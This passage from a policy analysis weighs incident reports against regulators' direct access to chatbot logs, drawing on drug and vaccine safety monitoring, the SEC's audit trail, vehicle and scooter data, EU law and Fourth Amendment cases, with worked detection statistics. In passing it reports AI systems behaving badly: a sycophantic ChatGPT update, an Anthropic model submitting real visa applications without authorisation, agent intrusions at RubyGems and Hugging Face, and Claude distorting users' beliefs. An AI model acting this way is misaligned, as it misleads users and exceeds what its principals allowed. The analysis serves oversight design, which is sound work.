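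After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors were used to bleeding in patients on warfarin, the older drug, and may have reported it less often. An early version of Sentinel supplied the number of new users of each drug, which the reports lacked, and in 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding rates among new users did not appear to be higher with dabigatran than with warfarin. The comparison was fairly rough. A later FDA study of Medicare patients found fewer strokes and deaths with dabigatran but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

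Researchers have also used Sentinel to measure a harm that they could not measure from individual reports. Some babies develop a blocked bowel whether or not they are vaccinated, so a single case after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it. In 2013, researchers using Sentinel's network estimated that one rotavirus vaccine caused about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. An earlier American monitoring study had found no increase. The FDA added the 2013 finding to the vaccine's label.

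All this is fairly cheap because insurers already collect the records to pay bills. The FDA's main Sentinel contract in 2014 was worth about $150 million over five years.

Sentinel would be harder to copy for chatbots. Insurance records usually include the outcome, such as a hospital stay, because the insurer has to pay for it, but chat logs seldom do. Insurers also have little reason to hide a drug's side effects, since they don't make the drug. A chatbot company would be answering questions about its own product, so its regulator would need much stronger checks for missing data.

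Sentinel is also less useful for medical AI than its size suggests, because insurance claims do not normally identify the make of a device, let alone the version of the software that read a scan.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail copies every order

On May 6, 2010, American shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value and recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, needed almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build a single record of orders for shares and options. This record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, began operating in phases in 2020, and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024.

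Suppose a pension fund orders 10,000 shares through a broker, which sends half the order to each of two exchanges. One half trades and the broker cancels the other. The broker and both exchanges report every step, and the Consolidated Audit Trail links their reports into one history. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this linking method a "daisy chain approach".

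An older system, in which officials request records from brokers as needed, covers only completed trades. It therefore misses evidence of *spoofing*, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before they are filled. The Audit Trail includes the cancelled orders. Officials have also cited its data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders, and in reviewing the 2021 frenzy in GameStop shares, as Gillison reported for Reuters.

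In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. The plan's forecast was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Spending cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the SEC's estimate. A forecast for AI logs could easily be as wrong, since one agent may produce hundreds of entries for a single task.

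The other complaint was about personal data. The original plan required customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC waived the requirement for social security numbers in 2020 and for most of the rest in February 2025, then made the changes permanent in January 2026 and let the exchanges delete what they had stored. An analyst can still follow one customer across several brokers using a code, but has to ask a broker for the name. That is a sensible compromise for share orders, but not for chats, which can identify people without a name.

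### The lawsuits over the Audit Trail

In July 2025, a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the system's funding plan as "arbitrary and capricious". Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) reports that the court delayed the effect of its ruling so the SEC could analyse the costs and reconsider who should pay them. The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, and opponents challenged the funding in the same court within days. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, has also demanded a refund of $119 million in fees, according to Law360's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC* (2026).

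These disputes are about money. *Davidson v. Atkins*, a Texas case, matters more for AI logs because the investors argue that the collection itself is unconstitutional and that Congress never authorised it. The court put the case on hold until July 15, 2026, while the SEC reviewed the system. A week after that date, the investors' lawyers asked the court to end the delays, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026). At the end of July the SEC was still seeking more time, according to the Washington Examiner's *The SEC's CAT has hidden in alleys long enough* (2026), an opinion article opposing the system. The constitutional question therefore still appears undecided.

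The SEC may change the system before any court rules. On November 20, 2026, it proposed to take over the Audit Trail from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers would still send substantially the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

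If Congress pays for the system, the claim that Congress never approved the collection would probably weaken, but the privacy claim would not, because the government would hold the same records more directly. A law on AI logs could avoid part of this dispute by stating who pays and what the regulator may collect, instead of leaving an agency to infer its authority from a general power to demand records.

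### China's electric vehicles report continuously

China requires makers of electric vehicles to monitor every car they sell. Each car has a terminal that sends readings to the manufacturer's platform, which passes data to public platforms. The State Administration for Market Regulation sets out this system in a national standard, *Technical specifications for remote service and management system for electric vehicles* (2025), whose current version took effect on December 1, 2025. Under the 2016 version, the readings included the car's position, speed and battery temperature. By the end of 2024, more than 18 million vehicles were sending live data to the national platform.

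The companion standard on data formats, listed in Code of China's *Technical specifications for remote service and management system for electric vehicles* (2025), includes a procedure for sending data late. This presumably lets a car that loses its connection in a tunnel send the missing data afterwards. AI regulators would need a similar procedure, because otherwise a company could blame missing logs on a network failure.

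A battery can show warning signs before it catches fire, such as one cell running hotter than its neighbours. The driver may not notice these signs and so can't report them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for dynamic monitoring and early warning* (2025), another standard that took effect in December 2025, covers live monitoring and warnings for cars already on the road.

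Outsiders cannot easily tell how many fires this has prevented. The platform's published research is mostly about the market and how people drive and charge their cars, which is more useful to planners than to anyone assessing the system's safety benefits. The total cost is also unclear, though manufacturers bear part of it because they install the terminals and run their own platforms.

Location data poses a greater privacy risk than battery temperature, because a record of where a car goes may reveal its owner's home, doctor and place of worship. A system built only to prevent fires could leave out the location until a warning occurred. The same approach would suit AI agents that run machinery, since their regulator may need the commands and sensor readings but not the names of the staff on duty.

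### Los Angeles's scooters

Rental scooters arrived in Los Angeles in 2017 and soon cluttered the pavements. To get a permit, companies had to send the city each scooter's location, and where and when each ride started and ended, through software called the Mobility Data Specification. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*, reproduced on FindLaw, the city wanted the data to manage its streets in real time.

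From complaints, the city would have learned only about scooters that bothered someone enough to call. With live data, it could also see whether a company had too many scooters in one district or too few in another. In 2019, the city suspended the permit of Uber's scooter business for withholding live data.

The records contained no names, but a rider whose trips start at the same house every morning is fairly easy to identify. The plaintiff, Justin Sanchez, cited research that two random points could identify half the people in a dataset of times and places. His complaint also alleged that the system recorded locations to within 1.11 centimetres. That is the size of the seventh decimal place of a degree of latitude, so the figure probably reflects the format of the coordinates rather than their accuracy. The U.S. District Court (2021) put the accuracy at "a few dozen feet", which is still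 precise enough to identify many homes.

The courts dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so they never tested whether the city needed live data on every trip. Weekly totals for each street might have been enough to plan parking, though not to remove a scooter blocking a wheelchair ramp that afternoon.

### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives regulators and researchers separate procedures for accessing these companies' data.

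The Commission or the national authority in the company's home country can require access to the data it needs to check compliance, and can make the company explain how its algorithms work. In January 2025 the Commission used its powers under the Act to request access to some of X's technical interfaces, so that its staff could directly examine content moderation and how posts spread. This is close to direct access, though the Commission had already opened an investigation.

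Researchers who want non-public data must first persuade a national authority that their project concerns a *systemic risk*, such as harm to minors or the spread of illegal content. The authority vets the researchers and sends the request to the platform. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) gives October 29, 2025 as the start date for this process.

By May 20, 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data, but none had yet received any (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own request and offer advice to later applicants in *If at first you don't succeed*. The Commission met platforms on May 19 to help launch the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

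A separate clause lets researchers use data that are already public, and the Commission has been more willing to enforce it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

Article 40 does not cover chatbots as such, although one that searches the web could qualify as a search engine. The article would still be a good starting point for an AI law, because it lets the regulator see the data itself and keeps researchers' access separate. The main change should be a firm deadline for each step, so that researchers don't wait almost seven months without receiving a single dataset.

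### What American courts allow

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. When an agency demands a company's records about its customers, both the company and the customers may have rights, and courts have treated the two differently.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned the rights of the company that holds the records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck this down by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before risking punishment. It suggested that an administrative subpoena, which needs no proof of wrongdoing but which a hotel can challenge, would be enough. The Court also refused to treat hotels as one of the few "closely regulated" industries, such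 as gun dealing and mining, where inspectors have more freedom.

By inference, an American AI regulator should be able to demand logs without a warrant if the developer can first ask a judge or another neutral official to review the demand. A law that fined a company for every hour it delayed would be vulnerable to legal challenge. Congress could try to make AI a closely regulated industry, but after *Patel* the courts might not agree.

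In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked an ordinance that would have required home-rental platforms to hand over details of their hosts and listings every month, so that officials could find illegal short-term rentals. He held that the platforms had their own privacy interest in these records, and that demanding nearly all of them every month, with no reason to suspect particular hosts, was probably unconstitutional. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and in 2020 the parties settled on narrower, less frequent reports.

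Of the rulings discussed here, this one poses the most difficulty for direct access. A standing order to send every conversation to a regulator looks much like New York's ordinance, and chats are more private than rental listings. An order for monthly totals, or for a limited sample chosen to test a stated risk, would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge. No court has ruled on any of these designs for AI.

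In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), a case about the customer's rights, the federal appeals court for the western states held that collecting the scooter data was not a search. It relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Riders knew the company tracked the scooter, and the data showed separate short trips instead of a person's whole life. According to ZwillGen's *Law Enforcement*, the ruling left open whether police would need a warrant for one customer's location history. The trial court had added that even if the collection was a search, it was a reasonable administrative one.

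Read alone, *Sanchez* would help an AI regulator a good deal, because chatbot users also type their messages voluntarily. But the Supreme Court later held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29, that police carried out a search when they obtained phone location records from Google, even though the user had switched the tracking on. The Court rejected the arguments that using an app means sharing one's information with the government and that a short stretch of data doesn't count. It also compared the records to emails and documents, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when a company stores them.

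Chat histories seem at least as private as a map of someone's movements, so a government demand for identifiable conversations would probably now count as a search. *Chatrie* did not overrule *Sanchez*, but it weakened both reasons for that decision. *Chatrie* matters less for counts that can't be traced to individual users.

Lower courts are already extending *Chatrie*. In October a federal judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a database of licence-plate sightings because an officer had searched it without a warrant (Smalley 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*). A judge in Virginia had taken the opposite view of licence-plate cameras, and that case is on appeal.

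The Constitution bans only unreasonable searches, so something can be a search and still be legal. *Chatrie* concerned a criminal investigation, where police normally need a warrant. A safety regulator would argue, as Los Angeles did with its scooters, that it is checking a product and not pursuing its users. That argument is much stronger if the law stops the agency from passing conversations to the police.

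Even queries that leave the data on the company's servers carry some legal risk. A private company can count as the government's agent when the law compels it to search. If a regulator ordered OpenAI to scan every conversation for signs of a crime and name the users, a court might treat the scan as a government search. An order to count harmful replies and return only totals would be easier to defend.

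The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, may also limit regulators' access. It restricts when certain online services can give the government the contents of users' messages. Courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots, so Congress should address it explicitly in any access law.

### European data protection

Under EU law, a regulator that collects personal data needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. These rules usually still apply to records with the names removed if someone can work out who the people are. Stricter conditions apply to information about health, politics, religion or sexuality, all of which are common in chats.

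The EU's top court applied these principles to bulk access in *SIA "SS" v. Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022). Latvia's tax office had asked a classified-advertising site for continuing access to details of every car on sale, including sellers' phone numbers. The court did not rule out such demands, but held that the tax office needed a clear legal basis. The office could collect only the data necessary for its specific purpose, and only for as long as strictly necessary.

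The EU could presumably require AI companies to supply use data if legislation stated the purpose and limits. An open-ended feed of conversations, kept in case it proved useful, would be hard to justify if regulators could answer the same question with queries or samples. The AI Office can already demand information and access to models, but its powers do not explicitly include a permanent feed of conversations.

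### Trade secrets

A developer may object that its logs would expose its own and its customers' secrets. An engineering firm, for example, might paste an unpublished design into a chatbot.

Article 40 lets a platform ask for changes to a researcher's request if access would endanger trade secrets or security. The platform must propose another way to provide the data, so it cannot simply refuse. This seems fair, provided officials test the platform's claim.

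In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that pesticide makers gave the US government, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. The ruling still allows a regulator to demand secret data as a condition of selling a product, but it means that an AI law should specify from the start which findings the regulator may publish.

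### When the regulator leaks

Hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings in 2016 and sold unpublished results to traders. The SEC's inspector general later found an "elevated" risk of leaks from the Audit Trail. According to Gillison's report, the agency could not monitor or block emails containing Audit Trail data between January 2023 and August 2024, and more than 200 of its staff had access to the data. The SEC accepted all the recommended fixes and said it had since tightened its controls.

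InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) reports that the American Securities Association, a trade group that opposes the Audit Trail, cited leaked SEC case files as proof of the system's danger. The leak did not involve the Audit Trail, but it is some evidence of how the agency handles sensitive material. In an April 2026 letter, the group had argued that hacking by AI models made the threat immediate. The group has a financial interest in shrinking the system, but it is right that the harm from a breach depends on what the agency stores. A billion conversations would give thieves far more to exploit than Sentinel's totals, which would be of little use to them.

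### Reuse by police and immigration officers

Apart from accidental breaches, governments also deliberately reuse data for new purposes. In June 2025 the US health department gave immigration authorities personal details that people had provided to get medical care through Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Several states sued.

Border Patrol units use bank records to analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation described by Cushing (2026) in *probable cause*.

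Chat logs would be more tempting than either, because people ask chatbots about visas, abortions, drugs and protests. If fear of such sharing kept them from asking, the regulator would also see less of the harm it is meant to find.

A law can forbid such reuse, make evidence obtained through it inadmissible and let users sue. These rules would help, but a later government could repeal them or ignore them until a court intervened. Leaving the conversations with the company protects users better, because the regulator then has none to hand over. Police could still get them from the company with a warrant, as they can today, but they would have to justify the warrant to a judge.

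## Incident reports and direct access compared

Constitutional and privacy law limit how a regulator could obtain use data. Whether the regulator should try depends on how much the data would add to incident reports, which a worked example helps measure.

Suppose that in a normal month, a chatbot with 10 million users encourages 100 of them, or 10 in every million, to stop taking medicine they need. The company then releases an update that doubles the rate, so the next month the chatbot does this to 200 people. Nobody at the company or the regulator knows that the rate has changed.

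### Ten reports instead of five

If people report 5 percent of cases, the regulator receives five reports in a normal month and ten after the update. Nobody knows the true share for chatbots, but 5 percent is plausible for medicines. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report 5 to 10 percent of drug reactions. Even very serious reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. Staff at one Australian centre, by contrast, reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions.

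Ten reports are twice as many as five, but small counts vary a lot by chance. If reports arrive independently at an average of five a month, the number *X* follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*X* ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ e^(−5) 5^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to 9, ≈ 0.03

Chance alone would therefore produce ten or more reports in about 3 percent of months. A regulator that watched 100 such products would expect about three false alarms every month. If it investigated only when a product had ten or more reports in a month, it would miss the doubling in 46 percent of months.

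Publicity could have the same effect. If a news story about chatbots and medicine raised the share of cases that people report from 5 to 10 percent, the regulator would receive ten reports instead of five, even if the chatbot had not changed. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention, new legal requirements and a drug's newness among the influences on reporting, and concludes that nobody can separate their effects. Chatbots change so often that some version is almost always new.

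The contents of the reports may be more useful than their number. A patient can attach the conversation, name the medicine and mention a stay in hospital. If all ten conversations took place after the update and eight concerned blood thinners, officials would have good reason to call the company that day.

### 1,180 flags instead of 1,090

Now suppose the regulator has direct access and uses a detector each month to check every conversation on the company's servers. The detector catches 90 percent of real cases and falsely flags one user in 10,000.

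| | Before the update | After the update | Chance of a count this high without a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 200 | |
| Reports | 5 | 10 | About 3% |
| Users flagged | 1,090 | 1,180 | About 0.3% |
| Real cases left after reviewers read the flagged conversations | 90 | 180 | Almost none |

The standard deviation of the normal monthly count is about √1,090, or 33, so a rise of 90 is about 2.7 standard deviations. This assumes the regulator knows the normal level from many earlier months. If it had only one earlier month for comparison, chance would affect both counts and the rise would be 1.9 standard deviations.

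The scan covers every user, but about 1,000 false alarms obscure the real cases, so it would reveal the problem only about a month sooner than reports would. After two months the regulator would have 20 reports where it expected ten, which is about as unlikely to happen by chance as the scan's result after one month. The update would affect another 100 people in that extra month.

The larger gain comes from reading the flagged conversations. Reviewers would need about 98 hours to read 1,180 conversations at five minutes each. If they judged them correctly, they would find 180 real cases instead of the expected 90, a rise of more than nine standard deviations. Some judgments would be difficult because a reviewer may not know whether the user's doctor had advised stopping the medicine.

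### When the detector or the users change

The number of flags can also rise when the harm does not, or stay level when the harm doubles:

| What happened | Real cases | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The update doubled the harm | 200 | 1,180 |
| The detector's false alarms rose from 1 to 1.09 per 10,000 users | 100 | 1,180 |
| The chatbot grew from 10 million to 10.83 million users | 108 | 1,180 |
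| The update doubled the harm, but the detector now catches only 45% of cases | 200 | 1,090 |

The last row is the most worrying because the regulator would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. This error could happen if the update changed the chatbot's style and the developers had trained the detector on older replies.

Dividing flags by users corrects for growth but not for a change in who the users are. If many nursing students joined and asked when patients should stop taking a medicine, false alarms would rise much faster than the number of users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who's in Charge?* when they looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe signs of this rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers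 could not tell whether Claude had changed, different people had started leaving ratings, or users had come to trust AI more.

A regulator could reduce these errors by having the company run the old and new detectors on the same conversations for a month. It could also compare two versions of the chatbot at the same time. If half the users received the update, reviewers would find about 90 real cases in that group and 45 in the other, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. News coverage and growth would affect both groups equally, so they could not explain the difference.

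Companies already make such comparisons, but only on what they choose to measure. Before releasing the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no measure of excessive agreement and released the update anyway, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A regulator looking at the same approval figures would probably have been reassured too.

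### The two channels on nine criteria

| | Incident reports | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown harms | Anyone who notices a new harm can describe it | Detectors find only known harms, though tools that group conversations may reveal others |
| Speed | One detailed report may be enough, but a pattern can take months | Days for a common fault, weeks or months for a rare one |
| Denominators | Usually missing | Available from the same data |
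| Causes | The company can investigate and explain | Logs show what happened, but often not why |
| Consequences | Often the reason for the report | Rarely recorded |
| Dependence on the company's honesty | High for company reports, low for reports from users and outsiders | High unless the regulator checks that the logs are complete |
| Privacy | Exposes mainly the people involved in an event | Involves searching everyone's conversations |
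| Cost | Moderate, and rises with the number of reports | Low for totals, high for reading conversations or storing them |
| Skill | Investigators who know the product | Statisticians and engineers as well |

Incident reports work better than direct access when a harm is new and obvious to the person who suffers it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Those incidents were technical failures that operators were already monitoring for, so monitors may miss an even larger share of harm to users' health or relationships.

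Incident reports work poorly when users don't recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that seemed most likely to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are too diffuse, private or personal for individual reports to capture, and that measuring them requires surveys and data from the companies.

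Direct access can also help find some harms that nobody has named. Anthropic runs Clio for this purpose when it launches new features, according to *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*. But the person reading the results still has to recognise that a group of conversations is a problem.

**Speed.** OpenAI finished releasing the over-agreeable update on a Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update. It could act this quickly because the fault affected so many conversations. In the medicine example, daily scans would find only about three more flags than the usual 36, too few to stand out.

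**Causes and consequences.** Use data seldom show what happened to a user after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 720 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 270 showed signs that the user had acted in a way that did not reflect their values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The researchers could count these cases only because the users mentioned them in the same conversation, so the true numbers are probably higher.

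Unlike a monthly count, a company's report can also explain an event. Hoefer describes how Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications after the practice form failed to load. That detail suggests a specific repair, while a count of unauthorised submissions would show only that something had gone wrong.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a voluntary US reporting hub for AI incidents would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The mandatory programme for cyber incidents, which also has to write rules, received $73.9 million in 2024.

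Scanning can be cheaper than that. If each of the 10 million users had 20 conversations a month, running Clio on all the conversations would cost about $98,000 a month at Anthropic's 2024 price. Reading the flagged conversations becomes expensive as the number of harms and companies grows. It takes less than one full-time reviewer for one harm at one company, but about 300 for 50 harms at ten companies of the same size. The regulator would also need people who could tell a dangerous update from a faulty detector, and few agencies have them.

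### Who is responsible for finding the harm?

A good argument for relying on reports is that they keep responsibility with the company, which understands its product best and can repair it. If the regulator had the same data, a company facing a lawsuit could point out that officials had seen it and raised no objection. A legal duty to report also makes concealment an offence in itself, so prosecutors could hold Cruise to account for its false crash report without proving negligence in its software.

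The weakness of this argument is that companies are responsible only for what they look for and recognise as reportable, and most of the 2026 incidents fell outside the legal duties. A law could also require both reports and access, and state that handing over use data neither fulfils the duty to report nor counts as official approval of the product.

Direct access would weaken the company's control over what the regulator learns. A regulator that can count cases itself can find unreported ones, and a company that expects this has more reason to report fully.

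With direct access, the company would still have some control, since it decides what its systems record and how long to keep the records. Reports from users, employees and other companies don't depend on those records. Outside researchers, for example, revealed what OpenAI's agents had done at RubyGems. If direct access replaced public reporting, the regulator could become more dependent on the company.

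### Surveillance and blame

In the medicine example, the detector wrongly flags about 1,000 people each month while finding 180 real cases. Officials who read every flagged conversation would see five or six private conversations from people the chatbot had not endangered for each real case. By contrast, someone who files a report has chosen to tell the regulator. A later government could also reuse the same searches for other purposes.

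Supporters of access can reply that companies already scan their users' conversations, so giving a regulator monthly totals adds little surveillance. That is persuasive for large totals, and the surveillance objection to them seems fairly weak. The reply is not persuasive for text or detailed summaries, which can identify people even without their names, and the objection seems decisive against sending a regulator every conversation.

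Officials may have reason not to want the data. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, critics blamed OpenAI partly because its staff had flagged the shooter's account but not called the police. A regulator that held the same flags would have faced the same criticism. In the medicine example, the agency would receive 1,180 flags a month, and if a flagged user died, a journalist could truthfully write that the government had known. Officials who feared such a story might order companies to withdraw harmless updates, or might avoid collecting the data.

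An agency that receives only reports can also be blamed for missing something. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received detailed complaints about Bernard Madoff for years before his investment fraud collapsed in 2008, and its inspector general later criticised it for failing to act on them. Declining access to use data would therefore only partly protect a regulator's reputation, and it would not help users.

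A better protection is to define the regulator's job in advance. The law could specify which figures the agency checks, how often, and how large a rise requires an inquiry. The agency would then be at fault for failing to make those checks, but not for every harm that appeared in the data. It should also request only what it can analyse. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask for one informative figure, study it, and use what they learn to choose the next.

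### Mixed designs

Regulators can use both incident reports and direct access. Bommasani and colleagues, who support adverse-event reporting, call it a "critical first step" and also want better monitoring after release. The 2026 incidents are some evidence that the two work well together. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became known, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Those developers had learned from the account of the break-in what to look for in their own records.

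#### Reports that open preserved logs

In this design, once there is a credible report, the company must preserve the relevant logs and the regulator may query them. The ten reports about medicine are weak evidence that the update caused harm, but a good reason to look further. Officials could have the company run its detector on conversations from the months before and after the update, then read all 2,270 flagged conversations in about 190 hours. Because the search would concern one product and one suspected fault, it would also be easier to defend in court than continuous collection.

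The regulator needs logs from before the update for comparison, so this design depends on rules about which data developers must keep, like those GovAI proposes.

The EU already has a loose version of this arrangement. According to *The Law of Stop*, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office can issue an alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert may lead the Commission to request access to the model, though the panel itself cannot compel access.

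If regulators could access a company's logs only after it filed an incident report, the company would have a new reason not to file one. Regulators should therefore also be able to access the logs in response to complaints from users, employees and affected organisations.

#### Random audits of unreported events

A regulator could also check a random sample of the events that a company decided not to report. Suppose the company's staff review 1,000 flagged conversations in a month and report none of them. An auditor rereads a random 100 and finds five that the company should have reported. The best estimate is that the company failed to report 50 events that month, though the true number could plausibly be from about 16 to 113.

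Audits also raise the expected cost of not reporting. In the earlier example, reporting cost the company less than not reporting only when the chance of discovery exceeded 20 percent. Auditing 100 of the 1,000 cases gives each unreported event only a 10 percent chance of discovery. Auditing 300 would be enough and would take about 25 hours at five minutes a case. The sample should also include some conversations that the company's detector never flagged.

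#### Routine totals

The cheapest combination is to keep the reporting system and require providers to submit regular usage totals for each version of the product, so that the regulator can calculate the rate of reported incidents. Insurers could use the same rates. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data.

With totals for both harm and use, a regulator could also estimate how many cases go unreported. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, did this for two eye medicines made by their employer. They compared the number of reactions people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the rate in a study that actively looked for reactions. An AI regulator could compare reports with the cases that reviewers confirmed in a scan. If reports doubled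 after news coverage but reviewers confirmed no more cases than before, publicity would be a likelier explanation than an increase in harm.

Reports can in turn test the detector. The regulator could check how many of the ten reported conversations the detector had flagged. If the detector caught 90 percent of cases, it would have about a 0.2 percent chance of flagging five or fewer of the ten. A result that low would be a strong sign that the detector had stopped working well, as in the example where the harm doubled and the number of flags stayed the same. A good result would be less conclusive, because people may report mainly the most blatant cases, which are also the easiest to detect.
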